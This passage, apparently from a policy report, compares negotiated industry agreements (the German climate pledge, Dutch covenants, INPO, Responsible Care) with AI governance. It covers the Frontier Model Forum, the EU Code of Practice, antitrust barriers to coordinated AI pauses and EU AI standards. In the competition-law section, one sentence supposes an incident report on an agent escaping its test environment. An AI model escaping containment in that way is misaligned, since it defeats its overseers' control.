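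In these terms, the problem for the British governments Wood describes was a high q. The American problem is partly a low r, because a president facing a hostile Congress cannot convincingly threaten new legislation. Lawsuits add to the problem, since they can take away what a firm gained from its agreement even when the regulator wants to honour it.

Who can block an agreement therefore matters a good deal. A German association with influence over policy is a party to the agreement and will use that influence to defend it, whereas an American campaign group with the right to sue has made no such commitment. The Dutch consulted environmental groups beforehand and drew on their expertise, which gave the groups less reason to attack the result. This worked in the Netherlands, where such groups already had a cooperative relationship with the government, but it worked badly in Project XL.

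The same calculation shows why an association's power over the government can be bad for safety. If the association can also stop the law the government is threatening, r falls as well as q, and the industry can settle for an agreement that costs it little.

### How the German climate pledge ended

In 1995, the Federation of German Industries and 16 other associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by up to 20 per cent by 2005, and the German government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. In *"Selbstverpflichtung" der Wirtschaft zur CO2-Reduktion*, the economists Kohlhaas, Praetorius and Ziesing (1995) objected at once that the government's goal was a fall of 25 to 30 per cent in total emissions. An industry can cut its emissions per unit of output and still emit more in total if it grows fast enough.

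In 1996 the associations revised the pledge and moved the baseline from 1987 to 1990. Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, compared the commitments with the statistics and found that industry had already achieved most of what it promised for 2005 by 1994 or 1995, before it signed. This was probably partly because the new baseline was the year of German reunification, when many inefficient East German plants were still running.

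The promise about the tax did not last either. After a change of government, Germany began an ecological tax reform in 1999 that raised the price of energy. Manufacturers had hoped for an exemption but got a large rebate instead, which the government justified by their efforts on climate. A second revision, in November 2000, raised the targets to 28 per cent by 2005 for carbon dioxide and 35 per cent by 2012 for all six gases in the Kyoto Protocol, again per unit of output. The government repeated its promise not to impose measures such as compulsory energy audits. It made an exception for EU law, and in 2004 Germany wrote the EU's emissions trading directive into national law. These events fit Wood's theory fairly well, since an election upset the bargain, as he would have feared, and industry was influential enough to get compensation.

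The pledge originally had no penalty, but the rebate gradually provided one. By 2012 the law allowed companies only 80 per cent of that year's rebate until the government had confirmed that industry as a whole had met its targets. RWI's *Statusbericht 2011 und 2012 zur Umsetzung der Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2013) concluded that industry as a whole had met them. Industry had met 18 of its 22 separate targets, and average achievement was 117 per cent.

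Oil refineries inflate that average, however. They reached 260 per cent of a modest target, which helped offset steel at 68 per cent, bricks at 63 and ceramic tiles at 56. Capping each result at 100 per cent would lower the average to about 95. Total emissions from the participating sectors fell by 24 per cent between 1990 and 2012, but the pledge was only one of several possible causes, alongside reunification, the energy tax, emissions trading and a deep recession. *Statusbericht 2009 zur Umsetzung der Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (Augurzky, Gülker et al., 2010) attributes much of the sharp drop in 2009 to the economic crisis.

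An AI safety pledge could fail in the same way. If developers promise to run tests that they already run, they will keep the promise without making anyone safer. A regulator therefore needs to know what firms would have done without an agreement, but firms have reason to withhold that information.

### Did the Dutch do better?

Negotiated agreements in the Netherlands, known as covenants, have a better reputation. *Voluntary agreements as a way to stimulate industrial environmental management* (2013) reports good results on ambition, compliance, goals achieved and changes in firms' behaviour. Compliance was no worse with ambitious covenants than with modest ones, and the ambitious ones contributed to larger changes in behaviour. Success was much more likely where a strong industry association was willing and able to act for its members, and also where the industry had a sensitive environmental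 image. Much of this evidence comes from people who took part, and they may have overrated their own work.

Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, examined why some Dutch covenants worked better than others. The attitudes of company decision-makers explained much of the difference, as did the parties' attention to keeping costs down. They think some of the Dutch lessons may apply only in corporatist countries, where organised business and labour regularly share in making policy, but that others could help elsewhere.

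It is harder to say whether the covenants caused the improvements. The consultancy CE Delft's *Ex-post evaluation of energy efficiency covenants MJA3 and MEE* covers two Dutch energy agreements between 2013 and 2020. The industries generally met their goals, and the agreements cost the government less than other policies would have. But CE Delft found no hard evidence that the agreements caused the savings, since firms also had other reasons to save energy. Companies said they particularly valued sharing knowledge within their industry. For AI, that might be worth having even if a covenant did nothing else, because a small manufacturer that buys its AI from outside suppliers has few other ways to learn what went wrong at another factory.

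National habits of cooperation may matter less than the structure of the industry. In *New ways of governing environmental pollution from business*, Bracke (2008) compared 12 European agreements and tested four possible influences: the country's policy tradition, the structure of the sector, competition within it, and whether the government had another policy ready to use. The structure of the sector and the available alternative mattered most. A government can create that alternative in any type of economy. Bracke also studied Flanders, where a new law made agreements more binding. The agreements became more formal and better thought out, but companies became less enthusiastic about them, and they lost some of the speed and flexibility that had made them attractive.

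### Management systems in Britain, Germany and the United States

Including Britain in a comparison helps to distinguish liberal economies in general from the United States. In *Green by Choice?*, Kollman and Prakash (2001) studied firms' uptake of two voluntary environmental management standards, the international ISO 14001 and the EU's EMAS. Adopting firms set up procedures for managing their environmental effects, and an outside verifier certifies that the procedures exist. Neither standard limits how much a firm may pollute.

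Many sites in Britain and Germany obtained certificates, but American firms showed less interest in ISO 14001, the only one of the two schemes open to them. Britain, a liberal market economy, therefore resembled Germany more than the United States. Kollman and Prakash began with the idea that firms avoid such schemes where they are on bad terms with regulators. This explained Britain and the United States but not Germany, where industry and government had often fought over how strict environmental law should be.

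They concluded that the kind of conflict matters. American conflict takes the form of adversarial legalism, Robert Kagan's term for making and enforcing policy through lawyers, detailed rules and litigation. German conflict was over the government's habit of prescribing what firms must do. They also argue that a country's response depends on whether a scheme regulates procedures or results. An American firm might hesitate to write a frank account of its own failings because an opponent's lawyer may later ask for it. The same worry could apply to records of AI tests, which would make a duty to document risks harder to introduce in the United States than in Britain, although the theory classes both as liberal market economies.

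### Two American safety programmes

American firms have nevertheless built a demanding safety association at least once. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the electric utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Teams that include engineers from other utilities inspect each plant every couple of years, and INPO grades it. The public does not see the grades, but the heads of the companies learned at a yearly meeting how their plants compared with everyone else's.

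The political scientist Joseph Rees told this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the utilities' position after the accident. Another meltdown at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how carefully the others worked. Unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, became much rarer during the 1980s, although new federal rules after the accident must also have contributed.

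Rees did not think peer pressure was enough without the state. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal licensing authority, shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and senior executives left. In the repeated game discussed earlier, INPO was good at detecting careless operators, but only the government could impose the harshest penalty.

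The chemical industry tried something similar with much less success. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, and their association made it a condition of membership. Members committed to codes on pollution, accident prevention and chemical handling. The programme was self-regulation, since the regulator took no part in setting the terms. In its first decade it had no outside inspections and no clear penalties for members that ignored the codes.

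Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using official data on toxic emissions from several thousand American chemical plants. Members improved no faster than other firms and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox attribute this to poor performers being able to join, benefit from the programme's good name and change nothing. The industry association later added certification by outside auditors.

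Both programmes were American and both followed a disaster, so the type of economy cannot account for the difference between them. The nuclear utilities had inspections and a regulator that could close a plant, and Responsible Care had neither. The utilities also had an easier task because there were only a few dozen of them and they ran similar reactors. Most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. Such conditions may be more common in coordinated economies, but an industry can have them in any economy.

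### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they compete with each other, like the chemical manufacturers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing advanced models and managing their risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their systems.

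The agreement to share information is a step forward for an industry in a liberal market economy, and it answers the objection that American competitors will never share information with each other. But in its first two years the Forum announced no inspections, no grades, and no penalties for members that break their commitments. On those points it was closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. It also had no negotiated agreement, because no government had accepted a target from it in return for holding off on regulation.

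A serious accident might change this, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, if the public blamed the whole industry. However, a customer who loses confidence in one developer's model can switch to another's, which a household in Pennsylvania could not do with its electricity, so a developer might gain from a rival's accident. The nuclear case suggests that the Forum's members would police each other strictly only if a credible public authority backed the Forum, but this inference rests on one industry with unusually little competition.

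### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best available test of co-regulation for frontier models. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to lead the drafting instead of asking an industry association to write it. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and national governments took part, and model developers had separate meetings with the experts. The final text came out in July 2025, about two months late, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. It commits developers to write their own frameworks for assessing severe risks, to decide in advance which risks they would find unacceptable, and to report to the AI Office on their models and on serious incidents.

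More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories.

The Code differs from the German pledge because the law applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies must show it by other means and can expect more questions. This makes the Code closer to the Dutch permit system, in which firms with acceptable plans got an easier procedure. The Code also gives signatories little reason to watch one another, because Meta's refusal to sign did not lead to a stricter law for Google.

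Signing the Code did not protect developers from investigation, either. The AI Office was investigating two developers in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had signed. A few months of enforcement is too short a time to show whether the Code has made any model safer.

A European regulator can make believable threats against mostly American firms, even if they don't belong to a German-style association, because it has a statute, the power to demand information, and control over access to a large market. Those powers are weaker against a company that is willing to leave or delay its products, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation. The American government is not a party to the Code, but it has attacked European digital rules and threatened tariffs over them, and it can put pressure on the Commission much as a hostile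 Congress could undermine the EPA. Developers that expect Washington to get the rules softened have less reason to do more than the minimum.

The theory's prediction has a better chance with everyday AI, but the EU has largely taken over the bargaining there. A German ministry cannot promise machine builders an exemption from the AI Act in return for good behaviour, just as it could not keep companies that had signed the climate pledge out of emissions trading. It can still offer advice, help with testing, or public money if an industry meets its targets. Germany's experience with the energy tax rebate suggests that money is the most likely of these to make firms keep their commitments.

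## Competition law and safety agreements between AI developers

Competition law forbids competitors to agree on matters they should decide separately, such as prices, output and the timing of new products. An industry association that persuades rival firms to take the same precaution may therefore be helping them break the law. If four AI developers agree to hold back their next models for six months of testing, their customers wait longer for better products, and none of the four has to worry that another will release first. A court could treat the agreement like any other deal between competitors to sell less.

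Competition law therefore helps determine which firms can work together on safety, yet Hall and Soskice mention it only in passing. Foster and Thelen (2024) try to address this omission in *Coordination Rights, Competition Law and Varieties of Capitalism*. They build on the legal scholar Sanjukta Paul, who argues that competition law gives some economic actors permission to act together, known as coordination rights, and denies it to others.

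### Who may cooperate with whom

Foster and Thelen distinguish two dimensions of competition law. Horizontal coordination covers agreements among firms that lack market power, as when thirty small makers of hospital software adopt a common safety test. Hierarchical coordination covers what dominant firms may impose on a market, for instance by tying up suppliers or buying rivals. The law can be strict or lenient on each, which gives four models.

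| Model | Cooperation among firms without market power | Control by dominant firms | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartelistic | Allowed | Allowed | Germany and Japan before the Second World War |
| Oligopolistic | Restricted | Allowed | United States in the early 1900s |
| Arm's-length | Restricted | Restricted | United States from the 1940s to the 1970s |
| Cooperative | Allowed | Restricted | Much of northern Europe after 1950 |

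Since the late 1970s, the United States has moved back towards oligopoly. American courts became much more tolerant of dominant firms, and cases about monopolies, restraints on suppliers and non-horizontal mergers fell from about a fifth of the Justice Department's antitrust actions in the 1960s and 1970s to 2 per cent in the following two decades. Over the same period, the authorities more often pursued agreements between smaller competitors, including piano teachers and church organists. The United States, which Hall and Soskice used as their model of a liberal market economy, has therefore shifted away from the arm's-length competition they described.

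European law started from a different compromise, the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which banned restrictive agreements but exempted beneficial ones. By 1980 the European Commission had approved several thousand cooperation agreements between small and medium-sized firms. The Commission has since become tougher on cartels and dominant companies, but it still exempts a good deal of cooperation on research, standards and information. Foster and Thelen place the EU near the border between the cooperative and arm's-length models. They present the two histories as illustrations of their framework, not a full test of it.

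Europe's tolerance of coordination between firms may not help with frontier AI, because it mostly benefits firms without market power. German machine builders could probably use it to test their AI-guided robots together. The leading frontier developers are few and large, and the EU's general exemption for joint research covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25 per cent. In Foster and Thelen's terms, a pact between such companies is closer to control by dominant firms, on which Europe is stricter than the United States.

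Under American law, two developers that agree to delay their models risk prosecution, but if one bought the other and the merger passed review, the combined company could delay both models on its own.

### An agreement to delay training

Suppose four leading developers agree on a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. If one developer's model reaches it, all four must stop training models that capable until an outside evaluator has approved the safeguards. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a similar scheme, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines several versions of it under American law.

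Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides alone to stop training does not violate it. If the four make a joint commitment, a court has to choose between two tests. Under the "rule of reason", it weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. Under the "per se" rule, it condemns the agreement without hearing any justification. The per se rule covers only a few kinds of agreement. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output, and an agreement to stop developing products looks a lot like the second.

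The developers could ask for the more lenient test, the rule of reason. The Supreme Court applied it to limits on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some rules. Even then, safety might not count in the developers' favour. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the Sherman Act does not let firms argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous about catastrophic risks to people who are not customers, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

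The terms that would make the agreement work would also expose it to a challenge under competition law. In the repeated game described earlier, a promise holds only if rivals can detect and punish cheating. Written rules on notification, inspection and penalties would give a court evidence that competitors made an agreement and of what it contained. Developers could reduce this legal risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work.

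AI developers also have little official guidance. The American antitrust agencies last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in late 2024 without a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complained about this when it asked for guidance on AI safety. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026. Until they finish, a firm can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

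In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It applies to American companies if their agreement affects the European market. The delay would probably fall under the ban, so the developers would have to show that it meets all four conditions for an exemption:

1. It must improve products or promote technical progress. Safer models might well qualify.
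2. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal agreements count benefits to the wider public only if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers. That is easier to show for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than for most products.
3. The restriction must be indispensable. The Commission could reply that the AI Act already lets it order a dangerous model off the market.
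4. The agreement must not eliminate competition. This is difficult if every leading developer joins, although they would still compete on price and on weaker models.

So the agreement is risky in both places, but has a somewhat better chance in Europe, where the law provides a way to weigh safety benefits. This is an inference from the rules, since no court or competition authority appears to have decided a case about a pause in AI development. Europe also relies more on officials to enforce these rules. Foster and Thelen report in *Coordination Rights and Competition Law* that European delegates to the treaty negotiations rejected American-style enforcement through the courts. European customers can now sue for damages, but not triple damages.

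The car industry shows why authorities distrust such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The German engineers had met regularly for years, as one would expect in a coordinated economy, and used those meetings to avoid making cleaner cars. A pact to delay dangerous AI has the opposite purpose, but an outsider would struggle to tell it from a pact to save money on research.

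The Commission objected to only some of what the car makers had discussed. It told them, for example, that they could standardise the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. The same distinction applies to AI, so other safety agreements are much less risky than an agreement to delay.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Delay training above a threshold | May be illegal per se | Probably banned unless all four conditions are met |
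| Share incident reports | Usually rule of reason; low risk if reports leave out prices and release plans | Low risk on the same terms |
| Use a common test method | Usually rule of reason; low risk if each firm decides what to do with the result | Normally lawful if open to all, transparent and voluntary |

An incident report that describes how an agent escaped its test environment helps rivals prevent the same failure. If the company also writes in the report that it will therefore postpone its model's release until March, rivals learn how long they can wait before releasing their own.

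### The waiver dispute of 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this legal question into a public dispute on 12 September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers should slow down enough for safety work to catch up, but not halt training. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it committed to this alone. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Amodei warned that some forms of the second step were "legally challenging", and asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

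Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Their main claim was that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, reducing the value of a paid subscription (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, carried in Fortune, 2026). The plaintiffs also pointed to a July statement by AI company employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,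 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is probably showing that there was an agreement. American courts require facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour, and four executives praising an idea in public may not be enough. Altman's reply can be read either as a refusal to be held back by antitrust law or as a promise to do only what the law already allows. No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

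The companies found little support in Washington. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that some senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of firms that wanted both regulation and an exemption, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Europe's top antitrust enforcer was no more encouraging, arguing that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

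Antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, mostly opposed an exemption too. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the Chamber published in November, reports their answers. The most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that the agencies should issue guidance, perhaps through prompt business review letters. One expert said industries had long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the developers had shown that they would not protect the public voluntarily, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one would have accepted an exemption. The Chamber gave no names or numbers, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold them.

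### Is the law or the rivalry the bigger obstacle?

Suppose the legal risk of an agreement lowers each developer's payoff by A per period for as long as the agreement lasts. In the earlier game, with a detection rate of one half, a developer that values the future at d = 0.8 keeps its promise only if cheating would earn it no more than 22 − 2A. This limit is 22 without legal risk and 16 with A = 3. If cheating would earn 18, the agreement fails because of the legal risk, and a waiver would save it. If cheating would earn 30, the agreement fails with or without a waiver. The numbers are invented, but they show that a waiver matters only when the earnings from cheating fall between the two limits.

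Competition law is probably not the main obstacle to sharing incident reports and running common tests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information without any waiver, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, though only models already on the market. Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well. Evan Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate implies.

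Competition law and rivalry are both serious obstacles to a delay. Competition law does not stop a developer from pausing alone, yet none did so when an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023. Anthropic has said that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead. This suggests that rivalry is the deeper problem. However, the usual remedy for rivalry is a joint commitment with inspections and penalties, which is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal. A waiver would let developers make that commitment, but they would still have to want it and be able to enforce it.

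A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same threshold would deal with both problems, since firms that obey a statute are not conspiring and no firm could lawfully gain an advantage by continuing. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, two months after asking for the waiver.

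## Standards bodies and private testers

Rival firms can usually agree on a common test method without breaking competition law if the process is open and nobody has to use the result. Standards bodies are private organisations that run such processes. Their committees have written rules for boilers, lifts and medical devices, and the EU's AI Act relies on standards bodies to turn its broad requirements for high-risk systems into specific ones that a developer can test. This is co-regulation, so the theory predicts that it will work better in coordinated economies. The evidence partly supports this, but the clearest difference is between Europe and the United States, and Britain is on the European side despite being a liberal market economy.

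### From legal duty to certificate

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act requires it to manage risks, use suitable data and keep logs, but does not specify which tests are enough. A standard fills that gap in six steps:

1. The European Commission asks one or more of the three standards organisations that EU law recognises (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard.
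2. The organisation passes the request to a technical committee, whose members come mainly through national standards bodies. The committee works by consensus, which means that it tries to settle serious objections but does not need everyone's support.
3. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the published text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect.
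5. A company that follows this "harmonised standard" benefits from a presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but must then show that the method is adequate.
6. The company checks its own product or hires a notified body, a tester that an EU state has authorised to check products against EU law.

The European Commission described most of this process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The EU has worked this way since 1985, when it began to limit product laws to essential requirements and leave the detail to standards. Egan (2000) wrote in *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting* that Europe delegated public functions to private interests, but public authorities kept the right to create and shape markets.

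Sellers of hiring software will check their own products. A company whose system identifies people by their faces may do the same only if it has followed harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs an outside tester, called a notified body. If standards are late, developers of these systems can therefore become more dependent on outside testers, who have no agreed test to apply.

### One German body and hundreds of American ones

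Germany has a single national standards body, DIN, which dates from 1917. In a 1975 contract, the federal government recognised DIN in that role and as Germany's representative in international standards organisations. In return, DIN promised to take account of the public interest, give officials places on its committees, and give priority to the government's requests. The agreement is a written version of what Hall and Soskice call an "implicit contract" between governments and associations.

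The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits more than 200 private organisations that write standards, and represents the United States in international bodies, but writes no standards itself. The American organisations include IEEE, a society of engineers, and UL, which began by testing electrical goods for fire insurers. Their fields overlap, so a company that dislikes one committee's draft can take its own proposal to another. Jay Tate compared national systems in the 2001 volume in which Hall and Soskice set out their theory, describing a German system organised around one body with close links to industry and an American one split among many competitors. On this evidence, the two countries look much as the theory predicts.

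Americans have written demanding rules despite competition between standards bodies. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code in 1915, after a series of fatal explosions, and most states made it law. Since 1996 a federal statute has required agencies to use privately written standards where practical. Britain, also a liberal market economy, has a single national standards body, BSI, much as Germany does. In 1979 BSI published a quality management standard that became the main basis for the international ISO 9000 series, which companies worldwide now use. So liberal economies can run industry-written safety rules well, at least for boilers and factories, which counts against the simple version of the theory's prediction.

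### Influence over international standards

A single national body may still give a country's firms an advantage abroad. Most international product standards come from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, in which each country has one member. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued that firms need more than technical skill and market power to influence these standards. A firm must also hear of a proposal early, while the committee can still change it, and its country must present one position. A hierarchical system like Germany's helps with both, because the same body passes news down to firms and takes an agreed position back to ISO. In the American system, the news often arrives late, and ANSI has to reconcile competing organisations.

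Büthe and Mattli tested this argument by surveying firms in several industries in the United States and Europe. They asked when firms learned of proposed international standards, how they tried to influence those standards, and how well they succeeded. European firms generally reported learning of proposals earlier and having more success in influencing them. Because firms judged their own influence, some of the difference could reflect how they see themselves.

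A parallel survey on accounting found the reverse advantage, which makes the argument more convincing. American accounting standards come from one private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, backed by the federal securities regulator. Continental European countries had no private body of similar standing, and their firms had less influence over international accounting rules than American firms did. The United States, a liberal market economy throughout, was therefore well organised for one kind of standard and badly organised for another. A country's standards bodies are probably a better guide to which AI safety rules suit it than its classification as a liberal or coordinated market economy.

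### Who writes the AI Act's standards?

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. If Büthe and Mattli are right, countries with one strong national body should do well in it. The committee's first chair was German and Denmark's standards body runs its secretariat, which fits their argument but hardly proves it. Nobody has published a measure of which countries' proposals end up in the committee's drafts.

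A weak national standards system also handicaps American companies less at JTC 21 than at ISO, because a company with a European subsidiary can join a European national body and send its engineers there through it. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) reports that JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, including many from large technology companies.

It is hard to tell who the experts work for. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, so the European Commission could give the Ombudsman no official figures. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted a little over half of the members it examined as coming from companies or consultancies. In reply, the Commission cited a questionnaire from that March in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made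 up more than half. Both counts could be roughly right if some consultants describe themselves as independent. Small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have an EU-funded organisation in the committee. The one for small firms leads the working group on risk management and quality management, while the environmental one mostly just follows the work.

### The Commission's growing role

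Hennessy and Mügge studied how the Commission hands this work to private bodies while trying to keep control of it. They used more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews, so outsiders cannot check some of their evidence. They conclude that the Commission has intervened much more than usual:

- It gave the AI work to CEN and CENELEC and left ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, in a secondary position. Companies can join ETSI directly, and the Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes there than the bodies representing everyone else.
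- Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings and review drafts. Seven were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. Two members of the committee told Hennessy and Mügge that officials objected when drafts departed from the AI Act. The Commission denies that its staff take part in the drafting.
- It assesses the finished standards itself instead of using outside consultants, as it normally would.
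- It rejected an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement. "Risk" in that standard means mainly risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights.

The Commission preferred to have national bodies decide rather than have companies vote for themselves, which is closer to DIN than to the American model. But the Commission's close supervision weakens the independence that, in Hall and Soskice's account, makes firms trust an association. Hennessy and Mügge share this worry and think the Commission's interventions could damage the legitimacy of European standards in general. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 also makes the advantage Büthe and Mattli describe less valuable, since a firm can persuade ISO and still have to follow a different standard in Europe.

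### Late standards

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed the drafts and found problems with how detailed they were and how they fitted together. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and to publish a standard without the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defended this as "an exceptional and temporary measure". Members in Europe and the American side at ISO still objected.

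EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the request. It appears to have been the only one with legal effect at the start of December.

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
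| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published; gives a presumption of compliance |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; publication planned for May 2027 |

The information on the drafts comes from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which do not give companies a presumption of compliance with the Act.

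These delays helped persuade the EU to postpone its high-risk rules. They show that even a mature standards system, with strong national bodies and decades of practice, can take years to write standards for AI. They do not show that coordinated economies are bad at writing standards, because JTC 21 includes every EU country and its subject is one on which engineers themselves disagree. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported.

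### Can engineers settle questions of rights?

A standard for a saw can specify how far the guard must keep a hand from the blade. Manufacturers and workers may argue about cost, but they agree on what an injury is. People agree less on what makes a hiring decision unfair.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria. Software that picks those 80 people makes no mistakes by those criteria. Yet it selects women at 60 per cent of the rate for men, and American guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything below 80 per cent as evidence of discrimination. To select both groups at the same rate, the software would have to reject some men who meet the criteria or accept some women who don't. The criteria themselves may also be unfair to women. An engineer can measure the selection rates and the errors, but a committee can't decide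 from those measurements alone whether to limit the errors or the gap in selection rates.

The European Ombudsman made a similar point when she opened an inquiry in September 2025. In *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, she said that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights, beyond technical matters. Marco Almada and Anca Radu go further. According to Crum (2025) in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, they argue that the AI Act undermines its own aim of protecting rights by borrowing the template of product safety law.

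CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more than is customary to inform and involve the public. A trade union representative has led JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness from the beginning, and anyone may comment on a draft at the public enquiry. The Commission adds that parliament and member states can object to a standard after it appears. It also refused to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because doing so would exclude AI developers and, with them, much of the technical expertise. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) argues that standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice".

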